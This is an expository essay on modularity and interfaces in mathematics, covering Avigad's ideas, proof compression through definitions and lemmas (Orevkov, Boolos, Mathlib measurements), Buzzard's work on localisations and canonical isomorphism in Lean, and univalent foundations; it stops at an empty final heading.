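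The argument about cosets uses only the group axioms and simple facts about counting, not primes, remainders or powers, so it proves Lagrange's theorem, that the size of any subgroup of a finite group divides the size of the group. The theorem also applies to 1, 3, 7 and 9, the numbers below 10 that share no factor with 10 except 1. They form a group of four under multiplication modulo 10, so the fourth power of each ends in 1. Outside arithmetic, the theorem applies to the eight symmetries of a square (rotations and reflections). Since 3 does not divide 8, none of them first returns the square to its starting position after exactly three repetitions.

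Other factors explain some of the contrast with Euler. Avigad notes that Euler made no effort to be concise and did not have the modern language of sets, which makes it easy to state that two sets have the same size. The modern proof also relies on someone having checked that the remainders form a group. Euler did not need the group axioms to generalise his result. Two years later he published a version for any integer $n > 1$ in place of the prime $p$, which covers the example with 10. The axioms made it possible to use the argument for things that are not numbers. Nobody had defined a group in 1761, so in this case the proof came before the interface.

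Both examples are good evidence that modular proofs can be easier to check and reuse. They are weaker evidence that modularity helps people work independently, because in each case one person rewrote a short proof of a known result. Avigad supports that claim with the more general observation that communities of mathematicians can develop results separately and share the theorems afterwards.

### Why clarity and reuse go together

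Mathematicians usually praise abstract concepts for their generality, but somebody has to find a concept worthwhile before it has other uses. Avigad's example is Richard Dedekind, who introduced his theory of ideals in the nineteenth century to improve on Ernst Kummer's work in number theory. Dedekind was pleased with the result before other applications were in sight, and ideals later became useful in algebraic geometry and functional analysis. Avigad wondered whether it was a coincidence that concepts that make one proof clearer can so often be reused.

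He answers that both effects have the same cause. A good interface keeps the information that matters to an argument and filters out the rest. The proof becomes clearer because readers have less to keep track of, and more general because it depends on fewer features of the original problem. The coset proof, for example, doesn't use the fact that the elements are remainders, so readers can forget that fact and the proof also works for other elements. Avigad and Rebecca Morris had made a similar point in *Character and object* (2014) about the functions called characters that Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used in his work on primes. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Philosophy, Maths, Logic and Computers*, Avigad described effective mathematical reasoning as "largely a matter of information management".

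The explanation is convincing but incomplete. A proof that uses only certain assumptions holds wherever those assumptions do, so removing an unused assumption can never make the theorem apply to fewer cases. But the wider theorem may not have any interesting new cases. Groups are useful partly because so many things satisfy the group axioms, which mathematicians had to discover by looking at examples.

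Filtering can also make a proof harder for people who know the original well. *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (Avigad, 2026) quotes a 1964 letter in which the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel described his disgust at Serge Lang's *Diophantine Geometry*. Siegel complained that his own contributions to the subject had been "disfigured and made unintelligible" by Lang, and feared that "senseless abstraction" would destroy mathematics before the end of the century. Siegel was almost certainly able to follow the book, but the filtering that made it clearer to readers trained in the new style had, for him, removed everything he recognised.

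Avigad had allowed for such disagreements in the 2017 essay. He accepted that the usefulness of a piece of mathematics depends on a person's background, talents and goals, and compared mathematicians to car buyers. Some people want a car for commuting and others for racing, but engineers can still measure fuel efficiency and storage space. He hoped a theory of mathematical design could find similar measures.

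### What Avigad leaves open

He did not have those measures yet, so his judgments of how hard a proof is to understand are informal, although he suggested that research on automated reasoning could make them more precise. A program that looks for proofs has to search its library for relevant facts and work out how a general theorem applies to a particular case. If researchers could show that a modular library makes these tasks easier for a program, they might also be able to explain why it helps people.

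Mathematics also has no single notion of an interface. A theorem's interface is its statement, and a function's may be its type and some known properties. A library's interface is the collection of definitions and theorems that outsiders may use, and the interface for objects such as the real numbers can be a list of axioms. Avigad found this untidy but not a serious problem, since computer scientists use the word just as loosely and can still be precise about particular mechanisms.

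Avigad (2023) later applied the idea to mathematics as a whole in *The design of mathematical language*. He pointed out that people can formalise the same ordinary text in set theory, type theory or other systems, and proposed viewing these systems as alternative implementations of mathematics. He wanted to describe the specification they all meet, though he said the chapter fell short of doing so. He also noted that a formal system's rules determine which definitions are allowed, but not which ones are good.

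Choosing good definitions involves deciding what to hide. The definition of a limit, for example, hides how fast a sequence converges, which someone calculating an approximation needs to know. The 2017 essay gives no procedure for deciding what to hide. Avigad says that it is often unclear in practice which information to leave explicit, and that mathematicians must use judgment and may revise the decision as a theory develops.

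Avigad also limits himself mainly to written definitions, theorems and proofs, because he thinks we do not yet have good ways to talk about methods, concepts and intuitions. He distinguishes between finding a proof and understanding an existing one, and starts with understanding because it seems more straightforward. He therefore gives good reasons to want a concept like the group, but says little about how anyone comes up with it or whether several people could share that work.

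Hamami and Morris (2019), in *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs*, deal more directly with how people find proofs. They adapt the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning to mathematics, and analyse the intentions that make up a plan for a proof and the reasoning used to construct it. They connect this account with Avigad's to define a modular presentation of a proof, and use that definition to advise mathematicians on how to write and present their proofs.

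## How much definitions and lemmas shorten proofs

Avigad had only informal ways to judge how much a good definition saves, but logicians can be exact about one kind of saving, the reduction in proof length. The size of the saving depends on what the definition does. It may abbreviate a longer expression. It may let us state a lemma that we prove once and use many times. Or it may require a stronger axiom, usually one asserting that a certain set exists.

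### Abbreviations

If 30 definitions each use the previous one twice, each can fit on a line, but the last one written out in full contains $2^{30}$ copies of the starting symbol, or about a billion. Real definitions can grow even faster. The French mathematicians who wrote as Bourbaki suggested that their definition of the number 1 would take tens of thousands of symbols. Mathias (2002), in *A term of length 4 523 659 424 929*, showed that it takes about 4.5 trillion. Whole theories expand too. Kohlhase, Rabe and Zholudev (2010), in *Towards MKM in the Large*, described a formal account of part of algebra that took 180 lines when each theory imported earlier ones, and more than 1,800 when a computer wrote out every theory separately.

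But a long expansion doesn't prove that we need the abbreviations. If each of the 30 definitions says "the previous statement and the previous statement", the last one expands to a billion copies of a single statement joined by "and". This is equivalent to one copy, so a proof can use that instead. To show that abbreviations are necessary, someone would have to rule out every such shortcut.

Nobody knows how much definitions can shorten proofs in propositional logic, which deals with statements built from simpler ones using words such as "and", "or" and "not". A Frege system is an ordinary textbook proof system for this logic, with a fixed list of axioms and rules. An extended Frege system also lets us name any formula with a new letter and use that letter from then on. Both systems prove the same statements, and replacing the letters with the formulas they stand for makes a proof at most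 exponentially longer. It is an open question whether, for some family of statements, the shortest Frege proofs grow faster than any fixed power of the length of the shortest extended Frege proofs.

The pigeonhole principle once looked like a possible example. It states that if $n+1$ pigeons sit in $n$ holes, at least two pigeons share a hole. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow found polynomial-length proofs with abbreviations in the 1970s, but in 1987 Samuel Buss found polynomial-length proofs without them. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) gives an estimated upper bound of $n^{20}$ for the length of Buss's proofs, which is $10^{40}$ for 100 holes. So abbreviations could make a great practical difference even if the answer to the open question is no.

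### Lemmas and the cut rule

Logicians write $\Gamma \vdash A$ to mean that $A$ follows from the assumptions $\Gamma$. They express the use of a lemma as the cut rule:

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash A \qquad \Delta, A \vdash C}{\Gamma, \Delta \vdash C}$$

In Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, $A$ is the lemma that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor. The left side of the rule is the proof of the lemma, the right side is the proof of the theorem $C$ from it, and $A$ does not appear in the conclusion.

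Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that we can always do without cuts, the steps in which a proof uses a lemma. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) gives a version of his argument, which repeatedly replaces a cut on a complicated statement with cuts on its parts until no cuts remain. Every formula in the resulting proof is part of the theorem or its assumptions, possibly with particular terms in place of variables. The procedure can copy a lemma's proof each time the main proof uses the lemma, so the resulting proof may be much longer.

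In 1979, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov found families of theorems that have short proofs with lemmas, but whose shortest proofs without lemmas grow like a tower of exponentials, $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$, where each successive theorem adds a level. In a simplified version of Orevkov's example, a set $I$ contains 0, and it contains $x+1$ whenever it contains a number $x$. We want to prove that $I$ contains some very large number $N$, and we may use the basic rules for adding powers of 2.

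Without lemmas, a proof has to go through 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $N$. A cut-free proof can apply the assumption about $x$ and $x+1$ only to particular numbers. Suppose it never applied it to some number $k$ below $N$. Then everything the proof used would still be true if $I$ contained only the numbers up to $k$, but the conclusion would be false.

To do better, let $A_1(x)$ be the statement that whenever $y$ is in $I$, so is $y + 2^x$. $A_1(0)$ is true because $2^0 = 1$. If $A_1(x)$ is true, we can add $2^x$ twice and stay in $I$, and since $2^x + 2^x = 2^{x+1}$, $A_1(x+1)$ is also true. The numbers that satisfy $A_1$ therefore have the same property we assumed for $I$, so we can repeat the argument with $A_2(x)$ as the statement that whenever $y$ satisfies $A_1$, so does $y + 2^x$.

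We can continue to $A_5$, where $A_5(0)$ is true. Taking $y = 0$ at each level, we get $A_4(1)$, $A_3(2)$, $A_2(4)$ and $A_1(16)$, so $I$ contains $2^{16}$, or 65,536. With one more level, we can show that $I$ contains $2^{65{,}536}$, which has 19,729 digits. Each formula contains the previous one twice, so the formulas double in length like the 30 definitions above, but the tower grows much faster.

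Six people could each check one level using these formulas, but without them the proof has too many steps for any number of people to go through. Here the right lemmas must come before any useful division of the work, at least if the workers must reason from $I$ one number at a time.

Statman and Orevkov constructed their theorems to make lemmas as useful as possible. In ordinary proofs, a lemma can make the proof longer. Aryal measured formal proofs in Mathlib, the main mathematics library for the proof assistant Lean, and found that 13% were larger with their intermediate claims than without them.

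### Boolos's curious inference

In "A Curious Inference" (1987), the philosopher and logician George Boolos described a problem that remains out of reach even if we allow lemmas. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, reproduces its five premises:

$$\begin{aligned}
&f(n,1) = s(1)\\
&f(1,s(x)) = s(s(f(1,x)))\\
&f(s(n),s(x)) = f(n,f(s(n),x))\\
&D(1)\\
&\text{if } D(x), \text{ then } D(s(x))
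\end{aligned}$$

We can read $s(x)$ as the next number after $x$, and $D$ as some property of numbers. The conclusion is that $f(5,5)$ has the property $D$, where 5 is short for $s(s(s(s(1))))$. The function $f$ grows very fast. The premises make $f(1,x)$ equal to $2x$, $f(2,x)$ equal to $2^x$, and $f(3,x)$ equal to a tower of $x$ 2s. $f(4,4)$ is already a tower of 65,536 2s.

First-order logic can quantify over numbers but not over sets of numbers. A first-order proof without cuts needs roughly $f(5,5)$ steps. Boolos showed that even in an ordinary textbook system, which allows lemmas, a first-order proof has at least $f(4,4)$ symbols. If a shorter one existed, removing its lemmas would give a cut-free proof no longer than roughly a tower of $f(4,4)$ 2s, which is $f(4,5)$ and far smaller than $f(5,5)$.

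Second-order logic can also talk about sets. Its comprehension axioms state that for any property we can write down, there is a set of exactly the things that have it. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains $x$, also contains $s(x)$. The definition that does the work is

$$N = \{x : x \text{ belongs to every inductive set}\}.$$

$N$ is inductive, and every inductive set contains all of $N$. By the last two premises, the things with property $D$ form an inductive set, so everything in $N$ has property $D$. It is therefore enough to show that $f(5,5)$ is in $N$.

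Ketland does this by proving that $f(n,x)$ is in $N$ whenever $n$ and $x$ are. The proof starts with $n = 1$. The set of all $x$ for which $f(1,x)$ is in $N$ contains 1, because $f(1,1) = s(1)$. If it contains $x$, it also contains $s(x)$, because $f(1,s(x))$ is two steps after $f(1,x)$. The set is inductive, so it contains all of $N$.

Suppose the claim holds for some $n$, and let $x$ range over the set for which $f(s(n),x)$ is in $N$. This set contains 1, because $f(s(n),1) = s(1)$. If it contains $x$, it also contains $s(x)$, because $f(s(n),s(x)) = f(n,f(s(n),x))$, which is in $N$ by the claim for $n$. This set is inductive too, so the claim holds for $s(n)$. The numbers $n$ for which the claim holds therefore form an inductive set, which contains all of $N$. Since 5 is in $N$, so is $f(5,5)$.

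The saving in Boolos's second-order proof comes from the words "every inductive set", which cover sets that we define using $N$ itself. It doesn't come from giving long expressions short names, since the proof fills less than a page without any abbreviations, according to Ketland's 2005 article. One definition is enough for all the exponentials here, whereas in Orevkov's example we had to write a new formula for each. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) adds that cuts cannot make the first-order proof short, because first-order logic cannot express the formula that we would need to cut. We could, however, define $N$ in first-order logic if we added the axioms of set theory, since the proof needs an axiom strong enough to provide the set, and set theory has one.

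Kurt Gödel had noticed the general effect in 1936. He considered arithmetic with numbers, then with sets of numbers, then with sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function $g$, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof at one level is longer than $g(l)$, where $l$ is the length of the theorem's shortest proof at the next level.

### Compression in Mathlib

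These results concern specially constructed theorems, so they don't show how much ordinary mathematics depends on nested definitions and lemmas. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that compression through such nesting separates the mathematics people value from the far larger mass of valid deductions.

Aksenov and colleagues represent a deduction as a string of basic symbols and a definition or theorem as a named piece of string. In one model, the order of the symbols doesn't matter. If the only symbol is 1, writing a million takes a million symbols. If we also name 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, we can write any number below a million with at most 54 symbols, nine for each decimal place. A few names therefore save an exponential amount. In the other model, order matters, and most long strings contain few repetitions worth naming. They prove that even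 if the number of named strings of each length grows polynomially, some strings can be shortened only by a constant factor.

To see which model mathematics resembles, they measured about 464,000 entries in Mathlib. An entry's wrapped length is the number of tokens (words and symbols) in its Lean text. Its unwrapped length is the number of basic symbols left after expanding every reference. If an entry $u$ refers $w_i$ times to each entry $v_i$, its unwrapped length is

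$$|u| = \sum_i w_i |v_i|,$$

where every basic symbol has length 1. Its depth is the largest number of references we have to follow in a row to reach the basic symbols.

The median wrapped length stayed between roughly 50 and 120 tokens at almost every depth up to about 300. The median unwrapped length roughly doubled with each layer, much as in the example of 30 definitions, and the largest was about $10^{104}$. This fits the model in which a few names save an exponential amount of length.

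However, the unwrapped length comes from copying out one particular proof, and there might be a much shorter proof without named results, as there was for the billion copies joined by "and". Copying out a lemma's proof also does not eliminate cuts in Gentzen's sense, because the copy still proves the general statement before the main proof uses it. We therefore cannot determine from these measurements whether ordinary lemmas ever save as much as Orevkov's.

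These results also reveal little about which entries produce the compression. One entry has only seven tokens and an unwrapped length of $10^{48}$, but it is just an abbreviation that refers to something deep. When Aksenov and colleagues counted only entries resembling definitions as named pieces, they found little compression. They call identifying the right set of names a central problem. This is a serious gap if their results are to be used as evidence for the value of concepts in particular.

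Aksenov and colleagues suggest that AI systems could decide which mathematics is worth exploring by combining compression with a version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, also recommend that AI systems look for compressible areas, but Freedman co-wrote both papers, so the two recommendations are not fully independent. Links may be a poor guide, since Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, found that the most central entries reflected the machinery of the Lean language more than mathematical relevance. They did not test links combined with compression, however. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) uses several criteria.

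### Short definitions that are hard to find

A one-line definition can save an enormous amount of work, so a definition's length is almost no guide to how hard it was to find. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that searching for the best definitions takes a lot of computation, and they leave open whether an AI system could do it efficiently enough to guide its exploration.

One of their arguments confuses the existence of short proofs with the ability to find them. They claim that short proofs for typical theorems of the form "no assignment of true and false satisfies this formula" would contradict P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions we can check quickly but not find quickly. This would follow only if we could also find those proofs quickly. If all such theorems had short proofs that were hard to find, that would contradict a different conjecture, NP ≠ coNP.

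Boolos's problem shows how large the difference can be. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave it to automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs on their own. The provers failed, even though they used higher-order logic, which has comprehension built in and so gave them all the axioms they needed. After they were given two definitions, one of an inductive set and one of the property that $f(x,y)$ belongs to every inductive set, several provers found the necessary lemmas and a short proof. A single definition combining the two also worked, and in one version of the problem a prover called E finished in a few milliseconds.

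The provers could therefore handle the lemmas but not the concept. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* still described the provers' method for guessing such formulas as far too weak in general. One likely difficulty is that an almost correct definition of $N$ may not shorten the proof at all, so the search gets no sign of progress.

Boolos did not have to search for the definition either. Gottlob Frege and Richard Dedekind had defined the natural numbers in essentially the same way in the nineteenth century, and the length of Boolos's proof includes none of their work.

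## Objects characterised only by their properties

Dedekind also gave one of the standard constructions of the real numbers, the numbers on a continuous line. In his construction, we can take a real number to be the set of all rational numbers (fractions) below it. The square root of 2 is then the set of rationals that are negative or have a square less than 2. Another standard construction uses Cauchy sequences, which are sequences of rationals whose terms eventually get as close together as we like. In this construction, the square root of 2 is the set containing the sequence 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, … and every other Cauchy sequence that closes in on the same point. The two constructions therefore represent the same number by different sets, one made of fractions and the other of sequences.

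Both constructions produce a complete ordered field, a number system in which we can add, subtract, multiply, divide (except by 0) and compare numbers under the usual rules, and in which every nonempty set of numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Any two complete ordered fields are isomorphic, meaning that we can match their elements one to one so that sums, products and order agree. There is only one such matching, because 0 and 1 must match 0 and 1 in the other system, so every rational must match the same rational there. Every real number is the least upper bound of the rationals below it, so it must match the least upper bound of the corresponding rationals.

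Unlike the group axioms, which many different groups satisfy, these axioms describe a single system up to isomorphism, so using only the axioms loses nothing except the details of the construction. Mathlib uses the Cauchy construction, but Asher and Pellegrino note that very few of its files depend on that choice. The rest need only completeness, the field axioms and similar facts, so Mathlib's contributors could switch to another construction.

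### Questions nobody should ask

In *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf imagined two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before they learn to count. Their fathers then tell them which sets the numbers are. Both boys learn that 1 is $\{\varnothing\}$, the set whose only member is the empty set. For Ernie, the number after $x$ is the set containing $x$ and all the members of $x$, so his 3 is $\{\varnothing, \{\varnothing\}, \{\varnothing, \{\varnothing\}\}\}$. For Johnny, the number after $x$ is the set whose only member is $x$, so his 3 is $\{\{\{\varnothing\}\}\}$.

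The boys agree on all of ordinary arithmetic but disagree about whether 3 belongs to 17. Ernie says it does, because each of his numbers contains all the smaller ones, so 17 has 17 members. Johnny says that 17 has only one member, 16. Benacerraf argued that nothing we do with numbers could settle these disputes, and concluded that numbers are not sets, or even objects. In his view, arithmetic describes the structure that all sequences like Ernie's and Johnny's share. He called the question of whether 3 is $\{\{\{\varnothing\}\}\}$ senseless, though he was also willing to answer no.

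We can use Benacerraf's example without accepting his conclusion about what numbers are. Membership is a detail of each boy's construction, so the interface should hide it. *Grothendieck's use of equality* (Kevin Buzzard, 2024) gives the example of whether 0 is a member of 1. With the standard definitions in set theory, the answer is yes for the natural numbers and no for the real numbers. Lean's numbers are not sets, so the question can't be written in Lean.

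Deciding what the interface should include is harder. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that any endless sequence in which each element has only finitely many before it could serve as the numbers. Benacerraf added that we must be able to calculate which of two numbers is larger. He described a rearrangement of the positive integers in which no computer program could always work out which of two elements comes first. It has the same structure as 1, 2, 3 and so on, but would be useless for counting. An isomorphism can therefore preserve every theorem of arithmetic without preserving the ability to calculate which number is larger, which users need.

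### Universal properties

The axioms for the real numbers are about elements and what we can do with them. A universal property instead describes an object by the maps into or out of it. For example, the product of two sets $X$ and $Y$ is usually defined as the set of ordered pairs $(x, y)$. We can build an ordered pair out of sets in several ways, but the universal property of the product does not mention pairs.

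It applies to a set $P$ together with maps $\pi_1: P \to X$ and $\pi_2: P \to Y$, called projections. These form a product of $X$ and $Y$ if, for every set $S$ and all maps $f: S \to X$ and $g: S \to Y$, there is exactly one map $h: S \to P$ such that

$$\pi_1 \circ h = f \quad \text{and} \quad \pi_2 \circ h = g,$$

where $\pi_1 \circ h$ means applying $h$ and then $\pi_1$. If $P$ is the set of ordered pairs, $h$ sends $s$ to $(f(s), g(s))$. But other sets also have the property. If $X = \{37\}$ and $Y = \{42\}$, the only ordered pair is $(37, 42)$, and any other set with one element is a product too.

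Suppose $P_1$ and $P_2$ are both products of $X$ and $Y$. Taking $S = P_1$ in the property of $P_2$ gives exactly one map $\alpha: P_1 \to P_2$ that agrees with the projections. Likewise, there is exactly one such map $\beta: P_2 \to P_1$. Both $\beta \circ \alpha$ and the identity map, which leaves every element where it is, are maps from $P_1$ to itself that agree with the projections. The property of $P_1$ allows only one such map, so $\beta \circ \alpha$ is the identity. The same argument shows that $\alpha \circ \beta$ is the identity on $P_2$. Therefore $\alpha$ matches the elements of $P_1$ and $P_2$ one to one, and it is the only matching that agrees with the projections.

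The argument doesn't depend on how $P_1$ and $P_2$ are constructed, so it works for anything with a universal property. It also singles out one isomorphism between the two objects, so we can tell which element of one corresponds to a given element of the other. Buzzard contrasts this with groups of five elements, which are all isomorphic, but in more than one way. For example, the five rotations of a regular pentagon form such a group, and sending each rotation to the same rotation done twice is an isomorphism from the group to itself. If we know only that two groups have five elements, we can't tell which of their elements correspond.

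Even so, mathematicians often prefer the construction. It is easier to define a function by $\phi(x, y) = y^2 + xy - x$, which assumes ordered pairs, than to write $\phi(t) = \pi_2(t)^2 + \pi_1(t)\pi_2(t) - \pi_1(t)$ for an element $t$ of an arbitrary product.

### Two ways to divide by 6

A ring is a system, such as the integers $\mathbb{Z}$, in which we can add, subtract and multiply under the usual rules but not always divide. (All the rings here are commutative, meaning that $ab = ba$.) Localising a ring means adding inverses for some of its elements. For example, adding an inverse for 2 to the integers gives $\mathbb{Z}[1/2]$, the fractions whose denominators are powers of 2. If we then add an inverse for 3, we get $\mathbb{Z}[1/2][1/3]$. We could instead add an inverse for 6 to the integers, which gives $\mathbb{Z}[1/6]$.

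In one standard construction, a fraction is a class of pairs, each with a numerator and a permitted denominator. In $\mathbb{Z}[1/6]$, the number 5/12 is the class containing $(15, 36)$. In $\mathbb{Z}[1/2][1/3]$, it is the class containing $(5/4, 3)$, in which the numerator is itself a class of pairs. The two rings therefore have different elements. They would have the same elements if we treated both as subsets of the rational numbers, but the construction also has to work for rings that do not sit inside a larger system with division.

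Adding inverses of 2 and 3 to a ring $R$ gives a ring with the same universal property as adding an inverse of 6. A homomorphism is a map between rings that preserves sums, products and 1. A localisation of $R$ is a ring $A$ with a homomorphism $R \to A$ that sends the chosen elements to elements with inverses. For any other homomorphism $R \to B$ that does this, exactly one homomorphism $A \to B$ agrees with it on $R$. If 2 and 3 have inverses in $B$, the product of those inverses is an inverse of 6. If 6 has an inverse $u$ in $B$, then $3u$ is an inverse of 2 and $2u$ is an inverse of 3. The same homomorphisms $R \to B$ therefore meet the condition in both cases, so exactly one isomorphism between the two localisations agrees with the maps from $R$.

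On paper, most mathematicians would treat the rings as equal, but Buzzard found that he could not do this in Lean. In 2017, Kenny Lau, a first-year undergraduate at Imperial College London, constructed localisations in Lean. The next year another first-year student, Chris Hughes, proved a lemma about them. For the integers with 2 and 3, the lemma shows that if we can write a number with a power of 2 as its denominator, and also with a power of 3, then it must be an integer. Buzzard wanted to use the lemma to prove a basic fact about schemes, the central objects of modern algebraic geometry. But Hughes had proved it for rings like $\mathbb{Z}[1/6]$, and Buzzard had rings like $\mathbb{Z}[1/2][1/3]$.

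Buzzard first worked around this by transferring the lemma across the isomorphisms. He had to prove one small result after another to show that the maps in the lemma agreed with the isomorphisms, and none of these results was useful elsewhere. He came to think it was a mistake to prove the lemma for one particular construction instead of for every ring with the properties of a localisation.

### A property strong enough to work with

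Working out which elements of a ring become 0 when we localise it turned out to need a different characterisation. In arithmetic modulo 6, for example, $3 \cdot 2 = 0$. If we add an inverse for 2 and multiply both sides by it, we get $3 = 0$. In general, an element $r$ becomes 0 whenever $rs = 0$ for some permitted denominator $s$.

To show from the universal property that 1 does not also become 0, we need a homomorphism to a ring in which 2 has an inverse and 1 is not 0, such as the integers modulo 3. For an arbitrary ring, we have to find a suitable ring each time, and textbooks use the explicit construction with pairs instead. Buzzard learned of this difficulty from the mathematician Patrick Massot. The universal property determines the answer, because it fixes the localisation up to isomorphism, but it does not give us a convenient way to find it.

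Neil Strickland suggested using another property. Let $S$ be the set of permitted denominators, which contains 1 and the product of any two of its elements. A ring $A$ with a homomorphism $f: R \to A$ is a localisation of $R$ at $S$ exactly when

- $f(s)$ has an inverse for every $s$ in $S$;
- every element of $A$ has the form $f(r)/f(s)$, with $r$ in $R$ and $s$ in $S$;
- $f(r) = 0$ exactly when $rs = 0$ for some $s$ in $S$.

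These conditions involve only $R$, $S$ and $A$, whereas the universal property involves every ring $B$. They also specify directly which elements become 0. In 2019, Ramon Fernández Mir, a master's student, used them to prove Hughes's lemma for all localisations, which gave a much cleaner proof of the result about schemes. Strickland's characterisation is not difficult to prove, but Buzzard called it "in some sense new mathematics" because it was not in the original argument on paper.

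Buzzard uses localisation to reject the assumption that mathematicians can develop a theory from a characterising property without any particular construction. But his evidence is only against the usual universal property of localisations, which he says may have been a poor choice. Mathlib now develops the theory from Strickland's conditions.

### When "canonical" means "equal"

The habit that caused trouble in Lean goes back at least to Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry around schemes. In a work published with Jean Dieudonné in 1960, he wrote that certain localisations "s'identifient canoniquement" (are canonically identified) and then put an equals sign between them. Buzzard found the word "canonique" hundreds of times in the first volume of that work but found no definition of it.

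Grothendieck had a good reason to want equality. His theory assigns the ring $R[1/f]$ to the region where a function $f$ is not 0. *A Univalent Formalization of Constructive Affine Schemes* (Zeuner and Mörtberg, 2022) explains that $x$ and $x^2$ are nonzero at the same points, so they describe the same region and ought to give the same ring. But $R[1/x]$ and $R[1/x^2]$ are only isomorphic, because we can write $1/x$ as $x/x^2$ but the classes of pairs that make up the two rings differ.

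In this case only one isomorphism fixes every element of $R$, so calling the rings equal does little harm. But calling isomorphic objects equal can hide necessary checks. For example, we can move the brackets one step at a time from $((A \times B) \times C) \times D$ to $A \times (B \times (C \times D))$ by two routes, and someone has to check that both send each element to the same place. This check seems unnecessary if we declare all these products equal.

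Worse, mathematicians also say "canonical" when there are several isomorphisms to choose from. If $ab = ba$ for all elements $a$ and $b$ of a group, we can follow any isomorphism into it with the map that sends each element to its inverse, and get another isomorphism. Number theorists use both versions of a central isomorphism in class field theory, and people in different areas prefer whichever gives them fewer minus signs. A theorem stating only that two such groups are "canonically isomorphic" fails as an interface, because its users must read the proof to find out which map they have.

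Buzzard does not think that treating canonically isomorphic objects as the same has led to false results. He believes that experts can fill all the gaps he knows of, and he considers the practice a useful way to reduce mental effort. But he objects that nobody has said exactly when it is allowed. He retells John Conway's joke that a map is canonical if you and the person in the next office both write down the same one.

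A more serious definition of "canonical" comes from *Dependent Type Theory as Related to the Bourbaki Notions of Structure* (2021). In a logic that enforces abstraction barriers, no expression can pick out a particular point on a sphere, because a rotation can move it to another point with the same properties. We could call a map canonical if such a logic lets us name it. This would rule out arbitrary choices, but it wouldn't determine which sign to use, because if we can name an isomorphism, we can also name that isomorphism followed by taking inverses.

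### Stating theorems for every version

One reply is to treat every object as Mir treated localisations, by stating each theorem for any object that satisfies a characteristic predicate, a list of conditions that identifies it up to isomorphism. Baanen and colleagues (2022) describe how Mathlib adopted this approach for fraction fields. The fraction field of the integers is the rational numbers, and a similar construction works for any ring in which nonzero elements never multiply to 0.

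Mathlib first defined the fraction field as a single construction from classes of pairs. But Mathlib had built the rational numbers differently, so they did not count as the fraction field of the integers, and people would have had to transfer every theorem across an isomorphism. In the second version, a field $K$ could be a fraction field of $R$ if the user supplied a suitable map from $R$ to $K$. The rational numbers now qualified, but Lean needed a renamed copy of them to keep track of the map, and some results still had to be transferred. The third version separates the map from the conditions it must satisfy, so users can treat the ordinary rational numbers as a fraction field of the integers.

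The drawback is that every theorem must mention $K$, the map and the conditions, even if its conclusion doesn't depend on them. For this reason, a later change to Mathlib took the opposite approach for class groups, which measure how far a ring is from having unique factorisation into primes. The definition of a class group uses a fraction field, but every choice of fraction field gives the same group up to isomorphism. Baanen, in *refactor(ring_theory/class_group): redefine class_group without fraction field*, proposed always using the standard construction of the fraction field inside the definition and putting the isomorphism at the interface. Mathlib's contributors therefore hide the choice of fraction field in one place and leave it open in another, depending on which causes less work.

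### Univalence

Univalent foundations, due to the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, change what equality means. In ordinary set theory, two sets are equal only if they have the same members. The univalence axiom states that for any types $A$ and $B$,

$$(A = B) \simeq (A \simeq B),$$

where $\simeq$ stands for equivalence, which for sets is a one-to-one matching. Every equivalence therefore gives an equality, along which we can move any statement about $A$ to $B$. The same holds for sets with structure, so isomorphic rings are equal as rings. Ernie and Johnny could move their theorems about numbers back and forth in this way, and they could no longer ask whether 3 belongs to 17.

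Under univalence, however, a set can equal itself in more than one way. We can match $\{0, 1\}$ with itself by leaving both elements alone or by swapping them, and each matching gives a different equality. Buzzard objected that Grothendieck did not use the equals sign like this. Eckl (2026), in *Grothendieck's Equality vs Voevodsky's Equality*, replies to Buzzard from within univalent foundations but concedes that these foundations do not provide a ready-made version of Grothendieck's practice. Univalence attaches an equivalence to each equality, so when there are several equalities, we may still need to know which one we are using.

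Zeuner and Mörtberg avoided this problem for localisations by treating each one as a ring together with its map from $R$, and considering only isomorphisms that agree with these maps. There is exactly one such isomorphism between any two localisations of $R$ at the same elements, so there is also exactly one equality. They used this to formalise a version of Grothendieck's construction in the proof assistant Cubical Agda, including the steps that had caused trouble in Lean. This is good evidence that univalence helps when a universal property has already removed the ambiguity, but univalence hasn't made all such work routine. *Univalent Foundations of Constructive Algebraic Geometry* (2024), which extends the theory to more general schemes, still relied heavily on canonical isomorphisms in its pen-and-paper arguments, and described formalising part of the theory as a substantial project.

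In software, two modules can have the same interface without being isomorphic. *Internalizing Representation Independence with Univalence* (Angiuli, Cavallo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a queue, from which items leave in the order they arrived. A programmer can store it as one list, or as two lists, one for arrivals and one for departures. Removing an item is usually much faster with two lists, but the same queue can then be stored in several ways, depending on how many items have moved to the departures list, so the two versions do not match one to one. Angiuli and colleagues first treat all the ways of storing the same queue as equal, which produces an isomorphism, and then use univalence to transfer proofs from the simple version to the fast one. The speed does not transfer, though it may matter most to someone choosing between the two.

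### Existence and the choice of property

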